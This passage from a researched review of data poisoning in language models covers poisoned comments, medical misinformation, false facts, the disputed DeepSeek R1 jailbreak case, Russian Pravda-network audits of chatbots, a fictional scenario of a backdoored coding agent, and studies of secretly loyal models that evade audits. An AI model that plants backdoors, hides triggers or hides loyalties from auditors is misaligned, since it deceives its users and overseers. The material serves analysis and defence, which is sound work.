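| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
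| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

When poison made up 0.1% of the training data, the smallest model kept about 40% of its slant after post-training and the two largest kept less than 15%. This poison was written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Poison written as plain text, which is closer to a real comment, moved the largest model by 18.2 points before post-training but had no measurable effect afterwards. The test used only 20 unseen comparisons for each pair of companies, so the remaining two or three points in the largest model could be chance.

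Before post-training, this result agrees with the 2026 backdoor result, where larger models were easier to subvert. At 0.001% poison, the slant grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model had also been trained on 20 times as much text, and therefore 20 times as much poison, which fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. After post-training, the two results seem opposed, because the backdoor survived every stage.

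The difference arises afterwards, probably because of what else the model learns. Clean examples do not affect a backdoor because they do not contain its trigger, but they are much more likely to change a preference between two carmakers. Post-training teaches the model how to answer questions and give opinions, and larger models are probably better at learning this too. The form of the poison also matters. Graf and colleagues used only questions and answers, not the factual texts that worked best in the 2026 backdoor experiment, so their study does not show what would happen to a preference learned from a hundred reference articles that presented it as fact.

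The effect of a false claim also depends on how much true text covers the same subject. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training language models on pairs of true and false versions of the same facts. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, more than 55% of answers changed from true to false. An attacker is unlikely to reach such a ratio on a subject with thousands of reliable pages. On an obscure subject, or in a language with few web pages, a handful of documents might be enough.

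### Medical falsehoods

In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and colleagues found harm from a much smaller amount of false text. They replaced small parts of the Pile, a public collection of training text, with false medical articles written by an AI model. TechSpot names general medicine and neurosurgery among the fields they targeted. One article was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

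When false articles replaced 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers were harmful, according to an Ars Technica report reposted as Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann works, describes the increase in risk as significant. Models trained on clean data also give some harmful answers, so the false articles account for only part of the 7%.

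The targets were narrow, which helps reconcile the low dose with the need for a high ratio. A thousandth of a percent of a training set can be a large part of what the set contains about a single operation or drug.

The team also estimated the cost of attacking Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data. A 0.001% share of that data is 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each, which an AI model could write for less than $100. That covers only the writing. In the experiment, the team put the articles directly into the dataset, while a real attacker would have to publish them where crawlers go and get them past the filters. At the success rate for comment fields, getting 40,000 documents through would take about 30 million attempts. An attacker with their own websites could need fewer, and the researchers noted that the articles could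 sit in parts of a page that browsers do not display, where visitors would not notice them.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its scores would have had no warning of the poisoning. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark results cannot be the main evidence of safety and recommends checking a model's output against medical databases.

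Oermann's team built such a check using a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Software extracts the medical claims from an answer and looks for them in the graph. The check runs on ordinary computers and works with any model. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in near-real time, missing about one harmful item in twelve. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in a hospital because doctors soon ignore a warning that is usually wrong. Someone also has to protect the graph from false entries.

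### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Most studies measure only the model's answer. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also tested how false facts affect a decision that depends on them. They gave eight models further training on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, with 1,000 statements for each country. They gave another copy of each model the same training with the true capitals. When asked directly about the facts, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

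The models then took part in a game in which a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards. The program's only clues were the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was in a certain group of four cards. It followed a fixed rule that could correct one wrong answer. Poisoned models that had apparently accepted a falsehood completely still acted on it in only a minority of cases. They caused the program to choose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthfully trained copies did.

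This is only partly reassuring, because the poisoned text also caused errors that nobody had planted. The share of correct choices fell in every model, by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. It fell most in Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, where choices of the false capital accounted for 10.3 of the 26.4 points. The rest were choices of a third city, which happened when some of the model's answers fitted the true capital and others fitted the false one. An investigator looking for the planted falsehood would not have connected these errors with it.

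A model could also pass a direct test and still make a bad decision. After training with half as many false statements, the smallest model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. The training had weakened the model's preference for the true capital without reversing it, and the direct test missed this because it recorded only which answer ranked first.

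Tian and Rizoiu repeated the exercise with real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various fire offences and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers further trained a model on text that included 100 passages from the false posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions did not mention arson. The claim was most frequent in public briefings, appearing in seven of nine.

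The model often failed to reproduce the number 183 but still repeated the story. In a further test, the misleading wording led the model to state that people had been arrested, even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24. A fact-checker who compared only the numbers would have passed those answers. The misleading posts made up a high share of a small training set (1.76%), so the results apply more to updating a model with a batch of recent social media posts than to pretraining on the whole web.

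### DeepSeek R1

All of these results come from models that researchers poisoned themselves. The best-known report of an outsider poisoning a commercial model is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post about R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pliny is the pseudonym of a researcher who publishes jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. His public code repository held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. According to the post, a short request that mentioned Pliny and his work made R1 drop its restrictions, even without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository, and they call this a real-world case of data poisoning.

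DeepSeek quite plausibly collected the repository, since developers routinely train on public code. But the post includes no training data or statement from DeepSeek, and its section headed "Confirmation" refers to one of Figueroa's own messages on social media. The post also doesn't compare the result with the same request using an invented name in place of Pliny's. That comparison would have shown whether the name mattered, since a model may drop its restrictions simply because somebody asks it to play a part. Pliny was also well known online by then, so a model could have learned what he does from ordinary articles and posts and imitated it without having seen any jailbreak from the repository.

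In a similar case from about the same time, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Pliny had made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene song lyrics with the help of text he had placed online months before. Pliny said that the attack used the model's search tool, and a security researcher at Cato Networks agreed that the model had found the text while answering, although some observers called it poisoned training data. The case for poisoning in R1 therefore depends heavily on the claim that the model was offline, and the post does not document how anyone checked this.

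Even if R1 learned from the repository, it may not have been poisoned in the strict sense, because Pliny published his jailbreaks for people to use, and a developer that collects them without checking has contaminated its own data. The recorded harm is also modest, as a chatbot gave answers it should have refused. DeepSeek could settle whether R1 learned from the repository by searching its training data for it, and could have prevented the problem by leaving out a collection openly labeled as jailbreaks.

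Others have nevertheless repeated the story with more certainty. Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", and cite the case as evidence that attacks on AI integrity are already happening. Their only source is the post that Pliny co-wrote.

There is better evidence that opponents of AI have got bad text into training data, though not that it has changed a model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports finding 564 different documents in Common Crawl that came from three poisoning and crawler-trap sites whose addresses people had shared on Reddit. One page from a crawler trap had also passed through filtering into FineWeb, a public dataset made for pretraining. The researchers knew where to look because the people who run these sites announce what they are doing, which state-run networks that flood the web with propaganda do not.

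## The Pravda network and Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

The best known of these networks is called Pravda, the Russian word for truth. It consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, and it has no connection with the Russian newspapers of the same name. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat. NewsGuard (2025) reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that Viginum traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

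Many researchers think the network's operators are trying to influence AI models more than human readers, a tactic they call large language model (LLM) grooming. Several teams have tested how often chatbots repeat the network's claims or Russian propaganda in general. Their results range from 5% of answers to about 70%.

### Millions of articles and few readers

The sites copy and translate posts from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels and publish nothing original. They appear to be fully automated, according to *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The translations can be crude. For example, the site aimed at Taiwan calls the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", a transliteration of the Russian spelling.

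The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the Pravda network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. News reports usually misstate this estimate as the number of articles the network published in 2024. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) extrapolated it from a sample of ten of the network's 97 distinct sites, which posted an average of 213 articles each over 48 hours in early 2025. A single site, in Serbian, supplied over half of the articles in the sample. The sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which posted 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the researchers thought their estimate was too low.

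The total for 2024 itself was probably lower. Pulse-Z cites figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or about 2.2 million for the year, and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025.

Hardly anyone reads these articles. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and scrolling often fails. The American Sunlight Project contrasts this with the easy-to-use website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. It concludes that the network's most likely audience is the software that collects pages for search engines and training sets.

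This is a reasonable inference, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The report itself gives two other possible motives, saturating the web so that other sites pick up the material and making a claim more believable by showing it to people in several places. The volume may also help to justify budgets. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence for this purpose, and volume is an easy result for a contractor to show.

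John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, has stated the intent most directly. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His own false stories appear on the Pravda sites, but NewsGuard does not show that he helps run them.

### Two routes into an answer

The network's articles could affect a chatbot in two ways. A developer might collect them as training data, and the model could absorb their claims. A chatbot might also retrieve them when it searches the web for an answer. The second route is easier to block, because a company can drop a site from its search results in a day but has to retrain a model to remove text from it.

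The two routes are hard to tell apart from outside. If a chatbot with web access repeats a false claim and links to a Pravda page, retrieval is the likely cause. If it repeats the claim without a link, it may have learned the claim in training, found it on a page it did not cite, or agreed with a leading question. Only a test with search switched off isolates what the model has learned. Most published audits used chatbots with search.

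### Evidence from training data

In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab reported that training data for language models had "already been compromised". It searched Common Crawl and found about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. These pages have passed the first stage of data collection, but they are still a tiny amount of text. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly crawl, they would make up about one page in 50,000.

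The researchers then tested whether a model had learned such text. They gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it would continue with the rest. It produced an almost word-for-word copy of a January 2023 article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, but that article came from RT, not the Pravda network. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed, so the test could not show whether any model has learned them.

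DFRLab's other tests suggest that getting a page into Common Crawl is often not enough to make a model reproduce it. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from the website of Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media, reached the archive without their text because it loads through scripts that the crawler does not run. Press releases on the same sites loaded normally, and the model could reproduce one of them.

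DFRLab cites the 250-document experiment to argue that 40,000 pages are dangerous. However, those documents taught models to respond to a rare trigger, while a claim about the war in Ukraine competes with a huge amount of accurate reporting. In the comment-section study, a planted preference for one company over another mostly faded in post-training, so weakening a false claim may not require the full retraining that DFRLab assumes. The danger is greater for invented stories that nobody else has covered. The RT article had been archived at least 17 times, which may have been enough for the model to memorize it, but a model that can recite an article when given its first sentence won't necessarily present its claims as true.

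The Institute of the Estonian Language tested the training route more broadly. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the institute asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives, in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. The models had no web search, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models took six of the top ten places, and Mistral's models came in the bottom third. Another Claude model scored the answers, which might have biased the results in Claude's favour, although disinformation experts checked its judgments. The test measures how well a model resists propaganda, but it can't show where a model that fails learned the claim.

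The best evidence that state media shape models through training comes from a study in *Nature* that concentrated on China and had little to do with covert networks. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports its finding that models had taken on the biases of governments that control their media. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* adds that this was most noticeable in those countries' own languages. A government that dominates publishing in a language already supplies much of the text from which models learn it, and does not need to hide it.

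### Evidence from chatbots with web search

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, drew wide attention to the network with an audit in March 2025. Its analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, such as the claim that Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. They put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

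The audit does not support the common use of its 33% figure as a measure of the network's influence. Only 56 answers (12.4%) linked to one of the network's articles, and chatbots sometimes gave such links while debunking a claim. Since the network copies everything it publishes, a chatbot could have picked up the same claims from the original sources. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious.

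Alyukov and colleagues repeated part of this test in April 2025 and got very different results. They gave four chatbots 13 English prompts: five from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked claims and five based on obscure stories found only on Pravda sites. They ran every prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to the network appeared in 34 answers (8%), almost all of them from Microsoft's Copilot, and just four of the 34 used the link to support a falsehood.

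All 34 links appeared in answers to the NewsGuard prompts or the obscure stories, and none in answers to the widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics that reliable sources have covered so little that unreliable ones dominate search results. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of prompts. Three prompts on widely debunked claims are weak evidence for this argument, and the team calls its study preliminary.

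Later audits also found few links to the network itself. For *Talking points*, an ISD investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war to four chatbots in five Western European languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source tied to the Russian state, but the set contained only two links to Pravda sites.

In July 2026, the think tank Demos looked at a different Russian operation. It took 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. The stories were extreme, and one claimed that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products. Demos asked five models about the stories in English, German and French and collected about 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda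 sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers endorsed the stories or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked them. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user that the group was under sanctions.

OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that only developers could use. Mistral similarly said the researchers had used a raw model without the checks in its finished product. These objections are fair if the results are taken to describe ChatGPT, but many companies build their own services on such raw models. In *Haversack of RAG*, a blogger at flyingpenguin accepts that chatbots play along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but denies that this proves anybody rigged the websites for AI.

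The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, deliberately looked for data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It commissioned questions on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave eight different answers. Some stated as fact that the village had fallen, while at least one said there was no evidence for it. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

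The largest election study comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which is accredited to NATO but outside its command structure. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) covers 18,263 answers collected from four AI search assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The share did not rise as the election approached, as it might have if somebody had been running a campaign. Pravda sites accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The assistants rarely identified these sources as such, although the answers were generally factual.

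In December 2026, Greene and Shapiro published *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, an account of their study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their software wrote 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about propaganda themes agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the share was lower for questions based on ordinary news. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often.

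### Why the rates differ so much

The table shows what each team asked and what it counted.

| Study | Questions | An answer counts if it | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, in neutral, leading and malicious wording | repeats the claim, even with a caution | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on false claims | supports the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions on the war, from neutral to malicious | cites a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
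| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | 50 extreme stories from one fake organization | endorses the story or treats it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI | Topics with hardly any mainstream coverage | repeats the claim, even while disputing it | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | A Latvian election, in Russian | cites a hostile-state source | 34.6% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Thousands of questions from propaganda and news | agrees with a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

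Greene and Shapiro attribute the high rates in earlier work mainly to small samples. A small sample makes a rate less precise but doesn't by itself inflate it, and Alyukov and colleagues found one of the lowest rates using just 13 prompts. The choice of questions matters more. GDI selected topics it already knew lacked reliable sources, so its 70% rate applies only to those topics and can't be compared with a rate for questions about Ukraine in general.

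Differences within a single study are better evidence because the models and the scoring stay the same. In the ISD investigation, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state sources, compared with 18% for biased questions and 24% for malicious ones. Some of the malicious questions were framed as a journalist's request for evidence of Ukrainian wrongdoing, and a chatbot that answers such a request is partly doing what the user wants. A test by Reporters Without Borders has the same problem, because its researchers asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned Russian outlets by name. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that three of the six supplied full summaries with links, which raises a question about sanctions law.

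Language made the biggest difference in Latvia, where the rate was almost nine times as high in Russian as in Latvian. ISD found little difference between languages, but it did not test Russian. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues asked chatbots about Sweden's 2026 election in Russian, 20.9% of answers cited hostile-state sources, so the pattern extends beyond Latvia.

Results also depend on definitions, particularly whether citing or repeating a claim counts as endorsing it. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim in order to dispute it. Counting only answers that presented the claim as true lowers the rate to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. The choice of which sources to treat as suspect can change a result just as much. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, found that 57% of answers to about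 180 questions cited state-aligned media, but its definition included Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, so the figure may mislead readers who take it as a measure of propaganda.

None of these figures measures how likely an ordinary user is to encounter Russian propaganda. Only the AI companies know what people ask, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish aggregated data on this. The audits show that chatbots give some users false claims and unlabelled state sources, but not whether this has changed any voter's or official's mind.

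### Manipulation or gaps in coverage

There is a case for manipulation even without the 33% figure, because somebody has paid for years to publish millions of articles that almost nobody reads, which makes little sense as an ordinary news business. Data voids do not rule out manipulation either, since a person who invents a story also creates the void around it. When the false story that Zelensky had banned Truth Social appeared, no newspaper had reported that he had not, so for a while the false story was the only coverage of the subject. Sadeghi, who also worked on the NewsGuard audit, argues in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that Russia, China and Iran exploit such gaps to get falsehoods into chatbots.

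Counts of Pravda links may also miss the network's indirect influence. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's articles cited in Wikipedia pages and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users write. ISD's *Link by link* found hundreds of other web pages that link to the network. If a chatbot takes a claim from one of those pages, an auditor will see a respectable source and won't count the claim as Pravda's. Models also take months or years to absorb new text, so a low rate of Pravda links today is weak evidence about models whose training data include the network's busiest period.

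The strongest argument for the data-void reading is that the network adds so little. A user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic to encounter a falsehood, and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. Even then, the same claim is usually available from RT, the news agency TASS or a Russian ministry, so the chatbot would probably have found it without the Pravda sites. Before the audit, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, had made a similar diagnosis in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Reliable publishers also create some of the gaps. As FDD points out, many put their articles behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media are open to everyone.

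Alyukov and colleagues add that exaggerating the threat is also harmful. Alarm about disinformation can lower trust in accurate news and increase support for repressive policies, and it gives the people who run these campaigns a success to show their funders.

The two readings could both be right, since one concerns what the operators intend and the other why chatbots sometimes repeat their material. But the Latvian results fit neither very well. The low share of Pravda links and the lack of a rise before the election count against a successful covert campaign, while the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where there should be no data void. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources for questions in Russian, a language in which Russian state outlets publish a great deal.

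On present evidence, the Pravda network is probably an attempt to influence machines, and it has been rather ineffective so far. Openly state-run media appear in chatbot answers much more than the network does, especially in Russian. Nobody has published a suitable test on a recent model, so it is unknown whether the network has changed what any model learned in training.

### Exclusion lists, labels and better coverage

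To test blocking as a remedy for manipulation, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for only one with it. But the list made no clear difference to whether answers agreed with the false claim, since 10 of 34 agreed in one condition and 13 in the other. Although the sample is too small to rule out an effect, the result is what one would expect if the claims are available from many other places.

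NewsGuard likewise notes that the Pravda network's operators keep adding domains, so any list goes out of date, and that blocking them all would leave the original sources in place. ISD suggests that AI companies maintain a shared list, which would let them share the work of updating it. Someone would have to decide which outlets belong on it, and under a definition as broad as FDD's, a list of propaganda outlets could easily include a major international broadcaster. A complete ban would also stop a chatbot from telling users what the Russian government says, which journalists and diplomats often need to know.

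Labelling avoids some of these problems. GDI accepts that a chatbot may use a state source if the answer names the source and notes when nobody else has confirmed the claim, as Claude's answer about Volnoye did. Chatbots are not yet good at this. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers that included a Pravda link without using it to support a falsehood, and only one of them described the linked site as a source of disinformation. More warnings would make answers longer and less definite, and a company may worry that users will prefer a rival chatbot whose answers sound more certain.

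Developers can also exclude the sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model for European languages whose training data excludes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and whose remaining Russian-language text was filtered by topic. Filtering takes less work than retraining a model, and it happens before the model learns from the propaganda. But a filter that removes Russian text about the war will probably remove some accurate text too, leaving the model with less to draw on when Russian speakers ask about the war.

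If gaps in coverage are the problem, the remedy is more reliable reporting where it is scarce. Alyukov and colleagues propose supporting journalism and research on neglected subjects. They also want search engines to warn both users and the chatbots that rely on search results when a query falls into a data void. Reporting is slow and expensive, and journalists cannot deny every story that somebody might invent. But it works against all sources of false claims, including those that are not on any list.

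In the Latvian figures, the assistants did best in Latvian, so such money should probably go to reporting in Russian at least as much as to reporting in small languages. Publishers could help by opening their articles to AI crawlers, but they would want to be paid. The cheapest option may be for the companies that run the assistants to have them search in several languages before answering a question in Russian, because nobody has to write new coverage of a topic if reliable coverage already exists in Latvian or English.

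## A compromised coding agent and the software of a whole economy

Unlike a chatbot that repeats propaganda, a coding agent (a model that writes and edits programs for its user) does not have to persuade anyone, because a computer runs the code whether or not anybody has read every line. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional account of what a foreign intelligence service could do with such an agent.

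The story takes place in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers use phishing emails to steal the login details of several pretraining engineers at a leading AI company. They use this access to learn how the company filters its data. Then they fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filters, and the company collects it to train its next coding agent.

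The finished agent writes good code for almost everyone. When it detects an American project, for example from the naming style of federal contractors, it sometimes adds a subtle flaw, such as a login check that fails in rare cases. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies adopt the agent within weeks, and Chinese intelligence uses the flaws to enter payment systems, military networks and industrial controls. The company discovers the problem nine months later. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, so government and industry in effect rewrite years of software.

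### Which parts of the scenario have evidence

Spies often steal passwords, so the break-in is believable without an experiment. The attackers may not need it, since they use it only to study the filters, and researchers without inside knowledge have already got some poisoned comments and most of one tool's faulty code past real filters.

Experiments only partly support the training step. The 2026 backdoor experiment showed that a backdoor from pretraining can survive clean post-training, but its agents repeated one memorized command. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment, models wrote insecure code in response to a trigger, and Matsuoka cites it as evidence that this behaviour can survive standard safety training. But the researchers trained the behaviour in directly instead of leaving documents on the web for a crawler to find. Neither experiment produced an agent that learned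 from public data to plant a different subtle flaw in each program, as the story requires.

A trigger as broad as "American software" could set off the backdoor before release, because the American company that trains the agent would test it on its own code. Banerjee and Aarne recognize this problem and suggest narrower triggers, such as a passphrase that spies inside a target firm slip into its files, or two cues that must appear together. A narrower trigger is harder to detect, but it also reaches fewer firms, and the attack scenario requires it to reach many.

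The story is also inconsistent about how common the flaws are. Nobody notices them because they stay within the normal error rate of AI-written code, yet the final attack exploits a "surge in vulnerabilities". The attackers' real advantage would be knowing what kind of mistake to look for, but they would still have to find each one, usually without access to the victim's source code. No experiment covers this step, and the story's figure of nine months before discovery is a guess.

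### One supplier, many firms

When two banks write their own software, their programmers make different mistakes, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one bank's software learns little about the other's. If both banks use the same coding agent, a single poisoned training run can put related flaws into the software of both.

Nobody has measured AI's share of new code across the whole industry, but it is already large. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still have to approve that code. In a survey by the software company Sonar, cited in the same article, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools,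 surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its 47% figure from the JetBrains survey.

In public activity on GitHub, coding agents opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). A pull request is a proposed change that somebody has to accept before it becomes part of a program. Agents opened over 40% of the total that month, up from 17% in March. Their share is much lower in the open-source code that a lot of other software depends on. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counted agents as co-authors of 10% of pull requests in a million critical repositories in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October.

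A few suppliers provide most of these agents. In Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), three agents account for 94% of the agent contributions on public GitHub that could be traced to a product, and Claude Code alone accounts for 83%. The count leaves out private code, and it measures some agents' work in pull requests and others' in much smaller steps. Surveys suggest a less concentrated market. Bogdanov's *AI Coding Agents* reports that 39% of developers in the JetBrains survey used Claude Code and 16% used OpenAI's Codex. A poisoned release of an agent used by 39% of developers would still reach a large part of the economy at once.

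The same concentration makes recovery expensive. At September's rate, agents would open about a billion pull requests on GitHub in nine months. The planted flaws would look like ordinary mistakes and differ between programs, so nobody could scan for them as security software scans for a known virus. A firm would therefore have to distrust every change the agent had made.

Banerjee and Aarne probably overstate the consequences. Firms keep earlier versions of their software, and code from before the agent's release would be free of this attack. Many agents label their contributions, which is how Amplifying could count them. Investigators would also have the poisoned model, and once they knew its trigger, they could have it write thousands of flawed programs and learn what to look for. The cleanup would still be enormous, but it would involve inspecting nine months of changes rather than rewriting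 years of infrastructure.

### From poorer performance to secret loyalties

The scenario describes one harm in a wider range. Banerjee and Aarne put sabotage at the mild end, because it makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests would reveal it. Political bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, could do a lot of damage in a widely used model, but testers can find it by asking the model many questions on sensitive subjects. Backdoors are harder to find than sabotage or political bias.

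Secret loyalties are a severe form of compromise. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term for a model that serves a particular person, company or state (the principal) and hides this from the people who run, use or audit it. A coding agent with a backdoor follows a fixed rule, but one with a sophisticated secret loyalty could work out for itself which firms to harm, when to hold back and how to avoid suspicion. Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable of this but might be soon.

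In a follow-up, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that the danger becomes serious once AI systems can train their successors, which he expects within a few years, because a loyal model could then pass on its loyalty without further help from the attacker. He also thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than bad goals that a model develops by accident. One reason is that there are only about 25 high-priority suspects for principal, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, so auditors could test for loyalty to each by name.

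An experiment suggests that this would help less than he hopes. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to favour one politician, but only with users who expressed certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate the loyalty and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that were not. The researchers then tested five techniques for exposing the loyalty. None worked when the auditor did not know which politician the models favoured. When the auditor did know, the highest success rate was 17%, and most of the techniques found little or nothing.

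These models are still far from the top of the scale. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that subtly favouring someone is very different from planning strategically on that person's behalf. Kwon and colleagues mention one released model that consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but this does not show that anyone had poisoned its data. The evidence also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Banerjee, Lamerton, Roger and Andrew Draganov, who led the main 2026 experiment on poisoned post-training data, are all co-authors of Kwon's paper.

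### Why states come first

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have the money and patience for a long operation, something to gain from weakening a rival, and a record of attacking nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. Their main deterrent is the risk that the victim will identify them and retaliate.

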